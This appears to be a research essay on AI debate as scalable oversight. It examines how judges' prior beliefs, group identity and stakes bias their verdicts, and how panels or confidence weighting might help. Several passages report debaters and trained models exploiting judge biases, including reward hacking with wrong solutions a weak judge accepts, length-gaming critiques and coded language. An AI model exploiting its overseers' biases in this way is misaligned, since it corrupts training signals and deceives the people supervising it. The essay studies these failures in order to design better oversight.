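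Early results on self-affirmation were promising. In experiments published in 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele gave people evidence against their views on subjects including the death penalty. Those who had first written about an important value were less critical of the evidence and changed their attitudes more. In further work with other colleagues, Cohen reported that this kind of affirmation could make people more open to compromise on abortion when their convictions or identities were salient.

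Political scientists later had trouble getting such effects. Nyhan and Reifler combined affirmation with corrections of political misperceptions in three experiments, one of them about climate change. Graphs reduced the misperceptions, but affirmation did not do so consistently. In 2022 Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together studies by several independent research teams, which had used different affirmation exercises and measured different outcomes, including factual beliefs, belief in conspiracy theories and dislike of the other party. Affirmation consistently had little effect.

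These null results weaken the emotional explanation but do not refute it. The exercise may fail to make people feel secure, especially online, where they can type a few sentences without much reflection. It also does not protect their place in a group, which may be what they fear losing. Writing about her love of music might help the pupil feel less foolish about having been wrong, but it would not stop her friends at church from avoiding her.

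Reducing hostility between groups has not helped much either. Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, made participants feel more warmly about the opposing party relative to their own, but this had no measurable effect on whether they intended to share true or false news. A reminder about accuracy did make people who share political news slightly better at telling the two apart, which is more consistent with inattention than with dislike distorting their judgment.

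### Professional judges

Kahan's prediction about skill seems to imply that judges, who are practised at argument, will be more biased than other people. In 2016 he and his colleagues tested this with 253 sitting American judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

Participants had to decide whether someone had broken an ambiguous law. In one case, the defendants had left reusable water containers in a desert where littering was illegal. Some participants read that the defendants were trying to help people crossing the border illegally, while others read that the defendants were a construction crew. In both versions, the legal question was whether a container left for later use counts as litter. A second case was about a police officer who disclosed confidential information, and its versions differed in which side of the abortion dispute the disclosure helped.

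Members of the public were influenced by their values, and interpreted the law more leniently when they sympathised with what the defendants were doing. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not vary in this way. The law students were only modestly less biased than the public, which suggests that legal practice matters, and that the result isn't simply due to unusually fair-minded people choosing law. But the study compared different people at one time, so it can't rule out that the more partisan students never become lawyers.

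Kahan and his colleagues attributed the result to professional judgment. Training and experience teach lawyers which features of a case matter, and they notice those first. This agrees with Kunda's point that wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a suitable way of reasoning. A judge's profession also expects her to follow the law whoever benefits, so her standing among other judges may depend on resisting the answer her political allies would like. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because judges have both the skill and a professional reputation to protect.

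*Heart Versus Head* (2015), by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie, reported experiments with more than 1,800 judges. The judges' rulings tended to favour litigants they found sympathetic, even when the sympathetic facts had no bearing on the legal question. Training may protect judges better against political bias than against sympathy for a litigant.

On questions outside the law, cultural values divided the judges in Kahan's study much as they divided the public. The judges split over the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues concluded that judges resist identity-protective cognition only when they are reasoning about law.

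The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is indirect. Judges interpreted new material in the legal problems, but on climate change and marijuana they reported opinions they already held, which could reflect whom they trusted or what they had read. A judge might doubt that climate change is a serious danger and still read a table of climate data correctly. To find out how far the skill extends, researchers would have to give judges unfamiliar evidence from outside the law, such as Kahan's table about gun bans, and compare them with equally numerate people from other professions.

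## What debate experiments show about judges with prior beliefs

A judge in an AI debate has to weigh unfamiliar evidence from outside her own field, which the court judges in Kahan's experiment never had to do. She also brings her own opinions to it. Most early debate experiments did not examine those opinions, but two recent ones recorded what the judges believed before the debate began. One used claims about COVID-19, on which Americans hold strong and opposing views, and the other used scientific developments that few people know much about.

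### Debates about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 of them as judges. Half had mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judges decided whether claims were true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospitalized patients. The claims came from a dataset in which experts had checked each one against journal articles.

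A judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could question both copies but could not open the sources they cited. Afterwards the judge answered again. In consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

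| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The improvements reported in the paper's abstract are debate's advantage over consultancy at the end of the session, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges (71.1 minus 55.9) and 4.7 for sceptics (69.0 minus 64.3). These figures differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

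The 4.7-point advantage is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A figure caption in the paper labels it significant, but with about 220 sessions on each side, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The researchers also tested whether debate's advantage over consultancy differed between the two groups, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

Consultants who argued for the wrong answer caused most of the harm to mainstream judges. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges gave it up in 60 per cent of sessions and sceptics in 39 per cent. When judges started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the groups differed much less, with 78 per cent of mainstream judges and 72 per cent of sceptics changing their answer.

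Trust could explain this, since people who accept mainstream science may be used to believing a confident source that cites references, which misleads them when the source is wrong. But the comparison uses only 76 and 64 sessions, many of them from the same judges, so it is only suggestive. Mainstream judges seem less likely to be misled when an opponent argues the other side. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of all consultancy sessions but only 9 per cent of debates.

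One weakness in the comparison between debate and consultancy is that the researchers did not assign judges at random. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were probably more careful than the full group, which may make debate look more effective than it is.

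Debaters arguing for the correct answers also had better material. Rahman and colleagues easily found reliable sources for those answers, but often had to search unreliable websites for material supporting the false ones. Debate is supposed to exploit this advantage, which may be smaller on questions where campaigners have spent years producing respectable-looking arguments for the wrong side.

### Whether the claims touched identity

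The 7-point gain among sceptics may not show that debate can correct people who have a position to defend, because sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges before the debates, at 62.0 per cent compared with 64.2. If answers to the claims had signalled membership of a group that rejects the science, sceptics should have started well behind, as creationists do on human origins.

One reason may be that many of the claims had little to do with the public dispute. The paper's examples include claims that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure and that flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses, and few people would lose friends over their views on either.

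Another reason may be that some correct answers fit sceptics' views and others did not. The claim about cloth masks is true, which suits someone who thinks masks are useless, but the claim about hydroxychloroquine is false, which is unwelcome to people who think doctors ignored a cheap cure. Averaging over both kinds of claim hides how sceptics respond when the correct answer goes against their views. Suppose they start out right on 80 per cent of the claims where the correct answer fits their views and 44 per cent of an equal number where it doesn't, an average of 62. If debate raised the first figure to 94 and left the second unchanged, the average would still rise to 69.

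Researchers could check this with the existing data by classifying each claim according to the answer sceptics would prefer. The paper does compare judges by confidence. Among judges who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 62 per cent of those with low confidence (40 or less out of 100) but only 33 per cent of those with high confidence (70 or more). We would expect firmly held errors to be harder to correct whether or not a group shares them.

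### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten topics on which they expected people to have weak opinions, including supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Each of the 507 participants judged only one session, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from an earlier one.

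Each person first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not developed aircraft that can fly faster than sound. They then answered a more specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research on them and then lost interest. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the second answer, which is wrong. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific question, and the person answered it again.

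Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 in the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance. The consultancy group's average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Guessing again after the debate could have moved the group's accuracy from 41 per cent towards 50, but it can't explain a rise to 57.6 per cent. People who were only guessing would also have abandoned right and wrong answers equally often. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started wrong switched to the right answer (35 per cent), while only 4 of the 38 who started right switched away from it (11 per cent). In the consultancy group, the corresponding rates were 41 and 44 per cent, as we would expect if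 people tend to follow a consultant who is wrong half the time.

These switching rates also show how much the low start matters. If the debate group had begun at 51.3 per cent and people had switched at the same rates, its final accuracy would have been

0.513 × 0.89 + 0.487 × 0.35 ≈ 0.63.

The gain would then have been about 12 points instead of 16.

Results from two other groups in the study provide a further check. These groups saw the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it.

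| What people did | Number of people | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Judged a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Judged a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The second and third groups started near 50 per cent and gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant on its own. The combined gain of 10 points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the 16 points in the paper's abstract. It is also close to the 7 points in the COVID-19 study.

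People who started with the false general belief gained the most. In the main debate condition, their accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, while people with the true general belief rose from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. Across all three groups, the 143 people with the false belief went from 28 to 44 per cent, and the 181 with the true belief went from 65 to 70 per cent. So debate corrected some mistaken people, but as a group they still chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. If their judgments had been used to train AI debaters, they would have rewarded the debater arguing for the wrong answer more often than the one arguing for the right answer.

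Carro and colleagues also asked whether a debate on one question helps people answer another on the same topic. Of 89 people who saw a debate, 50.6 per cent answered the first question correctly beforehand and 58.4 per cent answered the second correctly afterwards. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to the second question, but 58.4 per cent is not significantly above chance.

None of the topics is tied to membership of a group. Someone who learns that Concorde carried passengers faster than sound can change her mind without having to justify it to her family. The researchers avoided politically divisive subjects partly because such subjects often have no objectively correct answer. But evolution and human-caused climate change do have correct answers, and people hold strong views on them, so a similar experiment could use them.

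### Panels of judges

The highest human accuracy in the study came from combining the answers of three people who had seen the same debate. Among 72 such groups, the majority vote was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

The researchers assembled these panels afterwards from answers they had already collected, so the result is another way of looking at the same gain. Panel members did not influence each other's votes.

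Voting helps only if the members tend to be right. If three people judge independently and each has probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p).

If three judges each independently have a 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right 65 per cent of the time, but if each has a 44 per cent chance, it is right only 41 per cent of the time. Carro's results show the same pattern. After the debate, weighted voting was right in 86 per cent of groups where most members had started with the true general belief, but in only 44 per cent of groups where most had started with the false one. A panel drawn entirely from the church pupil's congregation would probably do worse on questions about fossils than a typical member judging alone.

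After the debate, one group of participants discussed the question for three to ten minutes in rooms of two to four. Their accuracy hardly changed (63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### When judges expect the AI to be right

Judges may also have a prior belief about the AI system itself. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions, covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then answered again after talking to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

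The researchers chose questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the model's answer every time. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right.

Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is like a debate with one turn each. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them less inclined to adopt the model's preferred answer, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The last result comes from an unplanned analysis, though it fits the COVID-19 study, where having an opponent mattered most when a single adviser would have misled the judge.

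Searching for evidence does not necessarily solve the problem. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

A judge who relies on the model's record and a pupil who relies on her church are biased for different reasons, but both favor one answer from the start. A debater who knows which answer that is can exploit that bias.

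A debater's rhetorical style may also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. When one side used a style meant to exploit a common bias, verdicts moved an average of 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers could not establish an effect for any single style. The judges' identities were not tied to who committed the crime, so this weakness exists even without a threat to identity.

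### AI judges with assigned beliefs and personas

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers also use AI models as judges. Giving a model a persona, a written description of the person it should imitate, seems to be a cheap way to study how different groups would judge a debate.

Rahman and colleagues wrote personas from real participants' survey answers, giving each person's age, education, politics, religion and beliefs about COVID-19. GPT-4o judges with these personas were right in 77 to 79 per cent of debates, compared with about 70 per cent for both human judges and GPT-4o without a persona. Accuracy was similar whether the debaters had seen the persona and could adapt their arguments to it (78.5 per cent) or not (77.3 per cent).

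The researchers take this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. But the model's higher accuracy doesn't mean that it judged as the person would have. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 66 per cent of the time with a persona and 68 per cent without one. Two judges who are right 78 and 70 per cent of the time would agree about 61 per cent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. In consultancy, however, the persona raised agreement with the human judge from 52 to 65 per cent. For debate, we can learn little from these results about how a sceptic or a conservative would decide.

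Carro and colleagues told models to hold either the true or the false general belief about a topic. Most models then answered a specific question about the topic in line with that belief. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate for five models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| AI judge | True belief, before | True belief, after | False belief, before | False belief, after |
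|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91 | 93 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86 | 99 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 95 | 18 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 100 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 100 | 4 | 20 |

Models with the false belief mostly stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most but still gave the wrong answer in four out of five debates. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 got worse, and so did Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model whose accuracy fell from 45 to 14 per cent. People who started with the false belief were easier to correct. Their accuracy rose from 28 to 44 per cent across the three groups.

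This doesn't show that AI models are more stubborn than people. The models had probably learned the correct facts in training, and gave wrong answers because the researchers told them what to believe. The instructions also told them to answer from the assigned point of view, but to change it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stays wrong may be giving more weight to the first instruction, as the researchers acknowledge. Without an assigned belief, the models started right between 85 and 93 per cent of the time. Debate then significantly improved only GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that was not quite significant.

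Small models can also respond to features of a debate unrelated to belief, such as the order of the arguments. When Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, held the true belief, it was right 95 per cent of the time if it read the correct side's argument first, but 29 per cent of the time if it read that argument second.

Some of Carro's personas included religion and politics. In one experiment, the researchers altered the internal activity of three small models to push them towards particular characters. They expected some of these characters, including a Christian conservative, a religious pessimist and someone afraid of flying, to hold false beliefs about science. With this change alone, Llama-3.1-8B chose the false answer before the debate 34 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 37 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. We can learn little about religion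 or politics from these small rises, because the characters combined several traits and no church has a position on most of the topics.

In another experiment, panels of AI judges discussed each debate. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed several models, each with a persona such as a lifelong Democrat or a lifelong Republican. Every debate went both to a panel in which most judges held the true belief and to one in which most held the false belief. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 per cent, but did not help the panels of Claude copies.

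The mixed panels differed from the uniform ones in both their models and their personas, so the experiment can't show which difference made discussion useful. It also did not test whether Democrats and Republicans judge differently.

### Affiliation and stake

These four studies tested the effects of several beliefs a judge may already hold, such as that vaccines don't work, that supersonic airliners have never existed, or that the AI is usually right. None tested the effect of group affiliation by comparing judges whose group likes the correct answer with judges whose group dislikes it.

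The COVID-19 study came closest to testing beliefs tied to identity. American sceptics about vaccines and masks may share political views as well as beliefs about the virus, and Rahman and colleagues recorded their judges' politics and religion. But they used political stance only as a control in their analysis of consultancy, and they chose judges for what they believed. A person can doubt vaccines because of something she read, without belonging to a group that expects her to.

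We learn even less from the studies about stake, meaning what a judge gains or loses by the answer. As in Kahan's experiment on gun bans, the human judges took part online, and no friend or colleague would learn their verdict.

Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus, which had no significant effect on their answers. Participants would earn it if GPT-3.5 became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on similar questions by imitating the way they had questioned it, but nobody earned it. The bonus gave them a reason to ask good questions, but not to prefer one answer over the other. A judge who owns shares in a vaccine company, or whose congregation will hear what she decided about fossils, does have a reason to prefer one answer.

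Researchers could separate the effect of prior belief from that of stake by adapting the test of group standing proposed earlier. Members of churches that reject evolution would judge debates about human origins, and a random half would know that other members of their church would see their verdict. If debate moved judges towards the correct answer in private but not when other members would see the verdict, the obstacle would be what they stood to lose. If it moved them equally little either way, the more likely cause would be prior belief or distrust of the scientists the debaters cited.

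## Choosing questions and judges for debate training

Suppose the pupil from the church later takes a job judging debates. The people running debate training could keep her away from questions about human origins, seat her on a panel with people of other beliefs, or let her judge alone and hope that the honest debater persuades her. None of the debate experiments compared these options on a belief tied to group identity, so advice about them has to be inferred from the psychology research, debates on more neutral subjects, and some arithmetic.

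### A threshold for judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell described debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments she could not have come up with on her own, and a biased judge who corrects a bias once someone points it out may reach an unbiased verdict. But a judge who accepts whatever supports her bias gives the debaters a reason to offer more arguments that support it. They therefore expected debate to work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They called this only an intuition, and warned that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many.

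In a well-known study of hiring, employers responded differently to identical résumés depending on whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. In a debate about whom to call back, an argument that relied on the name might look openly racist and put some judges off, but judges who shared the prejudice might accept it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found some evidence of a threshold among AI judges, with debate improving on consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of capability. They tested judges on code, logic and mathematics, so their threshold concerns ability and not bias. A person whose identity is tied to a misconception about fossils might fall below the threshold on that topic even if they are well above it on tides.

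An invented example shows why that matters for training. Suppose a judge picks the honest debater 85 per cent of the time when the truth is congenial to her and 45 per cent of the time when it is not. The winner of each debate gets a reward of +1 and the loser gets −1. The honest debater's average reward is then

0.85 − 0.15 = +0.70 when the truth is congenial, and

0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 when it is uncongenial.

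If the two kinds of question are equally common, this judge is right 65 per cent of the time. Debaters who can choose which answer to defend will still learn to tell her what her group believes, because the false answer wins more often when the truth contradicts that belief.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formalize this standard by calling a debate truth-promoting if debaters who play as well as possible end up with the true answer. They note that some debates may be so biased that an honest debater cannot win however many arguments he makes. In a simplified model, they show that he can always win if the answer depends on no more facts than he has turns, since he can reveal them all. But the judge in that model can check a fact and revises her beliefs exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. Tom, who distrusts scientists and cannot check their measurements,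 might discount each new fact.

Training can also teach a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the proposed solution, its approval kept rising while the trained model's accuracy eventually fell, because that model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic that argued against the solution largely prevented this. The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

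In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. A preference for congenial answers could likewise give one debater an advantage whatever the truth is, and a word limit would not remove that advantage. This is an inference, since the mathematics problems had no congenial answers.

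### Questions that can test a judge

To find out whether a judge is good enough, researchers need suitable questions. Irving and Askell listed nine properties to look for:

1. The experimenter knows the true answer.
2. False answers are plausible, and the judge does not already know the truth.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A complete proof is too long to fit in the debate, so that neither side can win by ignoring the other.
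5. The judge can check some of the facts.
6. Nothing like tone of voice or hesitation gives the liar away.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for reliable statistics.
8. The question touches a known bias, though this is optional.
9. Ideally, the question resembles the problems people will really use AI to answer.

The question of whether people are warming the climate meets most of these conditions but not the second. Someone who already accepts the science will choose the honest debater however badly he argues, so we learn little about the debate from her verdict. A narrower question would help, such as whether the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, has warmed or cooled since 1980. Few people know that it has cooled, as the greenhouse explanation predicts. But few would know which answer their party should prefer either, so the question might not involve their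 identity until a debater explained the connection. Some of the COVID-19 claims in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues had the same weakness.

Irving and Askell also learned from informal trials that the honest debater needs to know what the judge is thinking. In one debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson who sat through it picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. In a debate on an identity-linked question, this would let the church member say that she worries more about the soul than about fossils, but the dishonest debater would hear it too and could use her worry to win.

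### What each explanation recommends

The four explanations for why people resist correction lead to different advice. All of it is inference, because nobody has tested it on debates about beliefs that signal membership in a group.

If judges resist correction because they feel threatened, debaters should use calm language and avoid making them feel stupid. Irving and Askell wondered whether people judge calm, factual debates better or worse than emotional ones. If judges resist because they lack knowledge, the honest debater should refute the misconception directly, as a refutation text does. These recommendations conflict, because among readers whose self-image depended on their diet, refutation caused more upset than plain exposition. The honest debater could explain the mechanism first and point out the judge's error afterwards, but the opponent might point it out in the first round and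 call the correction an insult to the judge's faith.

If the group explanation is right, it would help to reduce what the judge could lose by her verdict. She should give it in private, and her employer should avoid giving her questions on which her friends expect a particular answer. If the knowledge explanation is right, those questions are worth keeping, because a debate can answer a person's own objections, as the conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs did.

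Privacy also has a drawback, because people tend to think more carefully when they expect to justify a judgment to someone whose opinion they don't know. The judge could write her reasons for an anonymous reviewer who wouldn't know her name or church, and whose views she wouldn't know.

The trust explanation implies that a judge needs to know where the evidence comes from and have some way of checking it. For example, a debater might quote a geologist who belongs to the judge's church. This conflicts with the group explanation, which seems to support hiding anything that could reveal which side a source is on.

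### Leaving questions out

The simplest option is to leave out questions whose answers signal membership in a group. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal for designing debate protocols, gives a reason to treat these questions separately. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones. The hope is that when designers do know where the errors are, they can use other methods to deal with them. Creationists' errors about evolution belong in this second group because they are easy to locate.

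If questions tied to people's identity are left out, the model gets no training from debate on them. It might carry over habits of honesty from other subjects, or it might repeat whatever its earlier training data favoured. The debate experiments don't show which. The omitted questions may also be among those on which people most need reliable answers, such as whether a new vaccine is safe. The list would need constant revision too, because new questions can become tied to political identity, as those about cloth masks did in the United States in 2020.

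Training the model to say that people disagree would not solve the problem. Irving and Askell want models to express uncertainty or disagreement where reliable answers are unavailable. That suits a dispute about values, but a model that called human ancestry uncertain would mislead people about the evidence. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*, but a designer who leaves out every controversial question treats them as the same.

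Designers could train a model on questions about evolution and the main causes of climate change without a judge, by rewarding it for giving the answer that the evidence supports. They need debate for questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and those are the hardest to screen for conflict with the judges' identities. Someone who wants to know whether a new drug works, for example, can't tell in advance whether the judges will be inclined to resist the true answer.

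### Rewording questions and hiding cues

Irving and Askell suggested that where people answer one form of a question badly, designers could switch to a form they answer better. In the surveys on evolution, many more Americans gave the scientific answer when the question began "according to the theory of evolution". But a judge answering that version decides only what the theory says, not whether it is true. A model trained on her verdicts may learn to report correctly what biologists think and still give her group's answer when asked whether humans evolved.

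Changing how the evidence is presented is safer than rewording the claim. People read politically charged tables with much less bias when they were shown the percentages, so debate rules could require debaters to state rates instead of raw counts. This helps only when the problem is that judges misread the evidence.

An easy way to hide party cues would be to forbid debaters to mention parties, churches or well-known activists, and to filter out names. The evidence that this helps is mixed, since conservatives' forecasts of Arctic ice moved about as close to the truth with party logos on the screen as without them. A debater could also get round the rule. Irving and Askell mention that an AI system might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing, and code words for a party would be just as easy to learn. A question about human origins is itself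 a cue, which no filter can remove. Hiding sources would also deprive a judge like Tom of information he could reasonably use, such as the fact that a Republican senator disagrees with his party about the climate.

### Excusing judges

Courts ask judges to withdraw from cases involving companies whose shares they own. Debate training could likewise exclude judges who stand to gain or lose from the answer to a question, and would lose little by doing so as long as enough other judges are available. The judges' employer would have to ask about investments, jobs and perhaps family, and some people would not tell the truth.

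Excusing judges because of a group they belong to is harder to justify. If everyone from a church that rejects evolution is excused, the remaining judges will include many secular people, whose friends also expect a particular answer. They will do well on human origins because the answer their friends expect is true. If a later question about religion has a true answer that they dislike, few people on the panel will be inclined to accept it.

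A test of skill can have the same effect by accident. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals, but warned that any method of selecting good judges must be checked carefully for bias. Suppose a company tests applicants with debates whose answers it knows, and the truth happens to suit liberals in all of them. Using the same figures as before, liberal applicants will average 85 per cent and conservatives 45 per cent. The company will hire liberals, who will be right only 45 per cent of the time when the truth doesn't suit them.

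If half the test questions suited one side and half suited the other, both groups would average 65 per cent, and the company could look for individuals who do well on both halves. It would do better to rank applicants by their score on the half that doesn't suit their side, because a debater will try to exploit them there. A high score on one subject may not carry over to another. Kahan's court judges resisted political bias when they interpreted the law, but their views on climate change divided along the same lines as everyone else's.

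### Pooling judges

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, is looking for ways to get reliable training signals from fallible people. The open questions in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda include whether to pool several judges, weight their verdicts by confidence, let them talk first or give them more time to reflect. The agenda lists people's "idiosyncratic priors", meaning beliefs peculiar to each person, as one source of error. Having several judges vote tends to cancel errors from such beliefs, but not errors that come from a religion or party all the judges share.

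Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, they show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. They also predict that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias. They think it is crucial to ask how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, as well as on average.

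The invented judges show how much accuracy a mixed panel could gain. Three of them vote, and each is right 85 per cent of the time if they welcome the truth and 45 per cent of the time if they don't. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Judges who find the truth uncongenial | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if errors are fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.5% | 45% |
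| 2 | 62.3% | 45% |
| 1 | 83.7% | 85% |
| 0 | 93.9% | 85% |

If panel members' errors are independent, replacing one member of a one-sided panel raises its accuracy on uncongenial questions from 42.5 to 62.3 per cent. The honest debater's average reward rises from −0.15 to +0.25, so the panel no longer rewards lying on average.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because all three judges read the same arguments. The last column assumes that the quality of the dishonest debater's case determines every vote. In 45 per cent of debates his case is too weak to convince any of the judges, in 40 per cent it convinces only the judges who already like his answer, and in 15 per cent it convinces all three. Each judge is right as often as before, but a panel with two judges who like the false answer does no better than one of them alone. If only some debates go this way and errors are independent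 in the rest, the honest debater stops winning most debates before that panel once the share that go this way passes about 71 per cent.

Shared errors are a serious problem for panels of AI judges. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula that implies that K judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth about

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In its tests of small language models, the best of ten three-member juries was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of a panel of nine in its title, and by this formula that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. People from different backgrounds may have less in common than language models do, but researchers have not measured how far their errors overlap in debates about identity-linked beliefs.

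Rewarding debaters by the average vote reduces the damage from errors that judges share. Kenton and colleagues do something like this, asking their AI judge for eight separate verdicts and rewarding the debater with the share of votes won. If the truth is unwelcome to two of three judges, the honest debater's average reward under this rule is +0.17, whether or not the judges err together. With four judges, two from each side, it is +0.30 no matter which side finds the truth unwelcome.

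Balancing the panel works only because the two accuracy rates, 85 and 45 per cent, add up to more than 100. If judges were right 70 per cent of the time on congenial questions and 25 per cent on uncongenial ones, the honest debater would average −0.05 before a balanced panel. Someone also has to decide which groups to balance. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans may still consist entirely of churchgoers, or entirely of people who have never met a churchgoer.

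Another objection to balance is that it lowers accuracy when one group is usually right. Suppose the truth suits liberals on 80 per cent of questions. If judges' errors are independent, a panel of three liberals would be right 83.6 per cent of the time, while mixed panels of three, half with a liberal majority and half with a conservative one, would be right 73.0 per cent of the time. The liberal panel is therefore the better choice for a single decision. But if its verdicts were used as training rewards, then on the other 20 per cent of questions they would teach debaters to defend falsehoods that liberals like, which is the weakness that worries Voudouris and his co-authors.

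Letting panel members talk before they vote is risky. In the study by Carro and colleagues, discussion did not make human judges more accurate. When the researchers required panels of three copies of Claude to agree, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent. So discussion may help a mixed panel and harm a uniform one, at least among AI judges with assigned beliefs. A church member outnumbered by secular colleagues might also agree with them to get along, and the employer would lose the independent vote it hired her for.

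### Weighting by confidence

Weighted votes gave the highest accuracy among the human judges in Carro's study. Confidence also helped to identify correct verdicts. Of the people whose verdicts Carro and colleagues pooled, 61.3 per cent were right after a debate, compared with 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

Using only those verdicts would discard nearly three-quarters of the data. Kovařík and Carey also allow for a judge who ignores a suspicious or uninformative debate, which would also lose data. The discarded debates would probably include many on the hardest questions, where training might be most useful.

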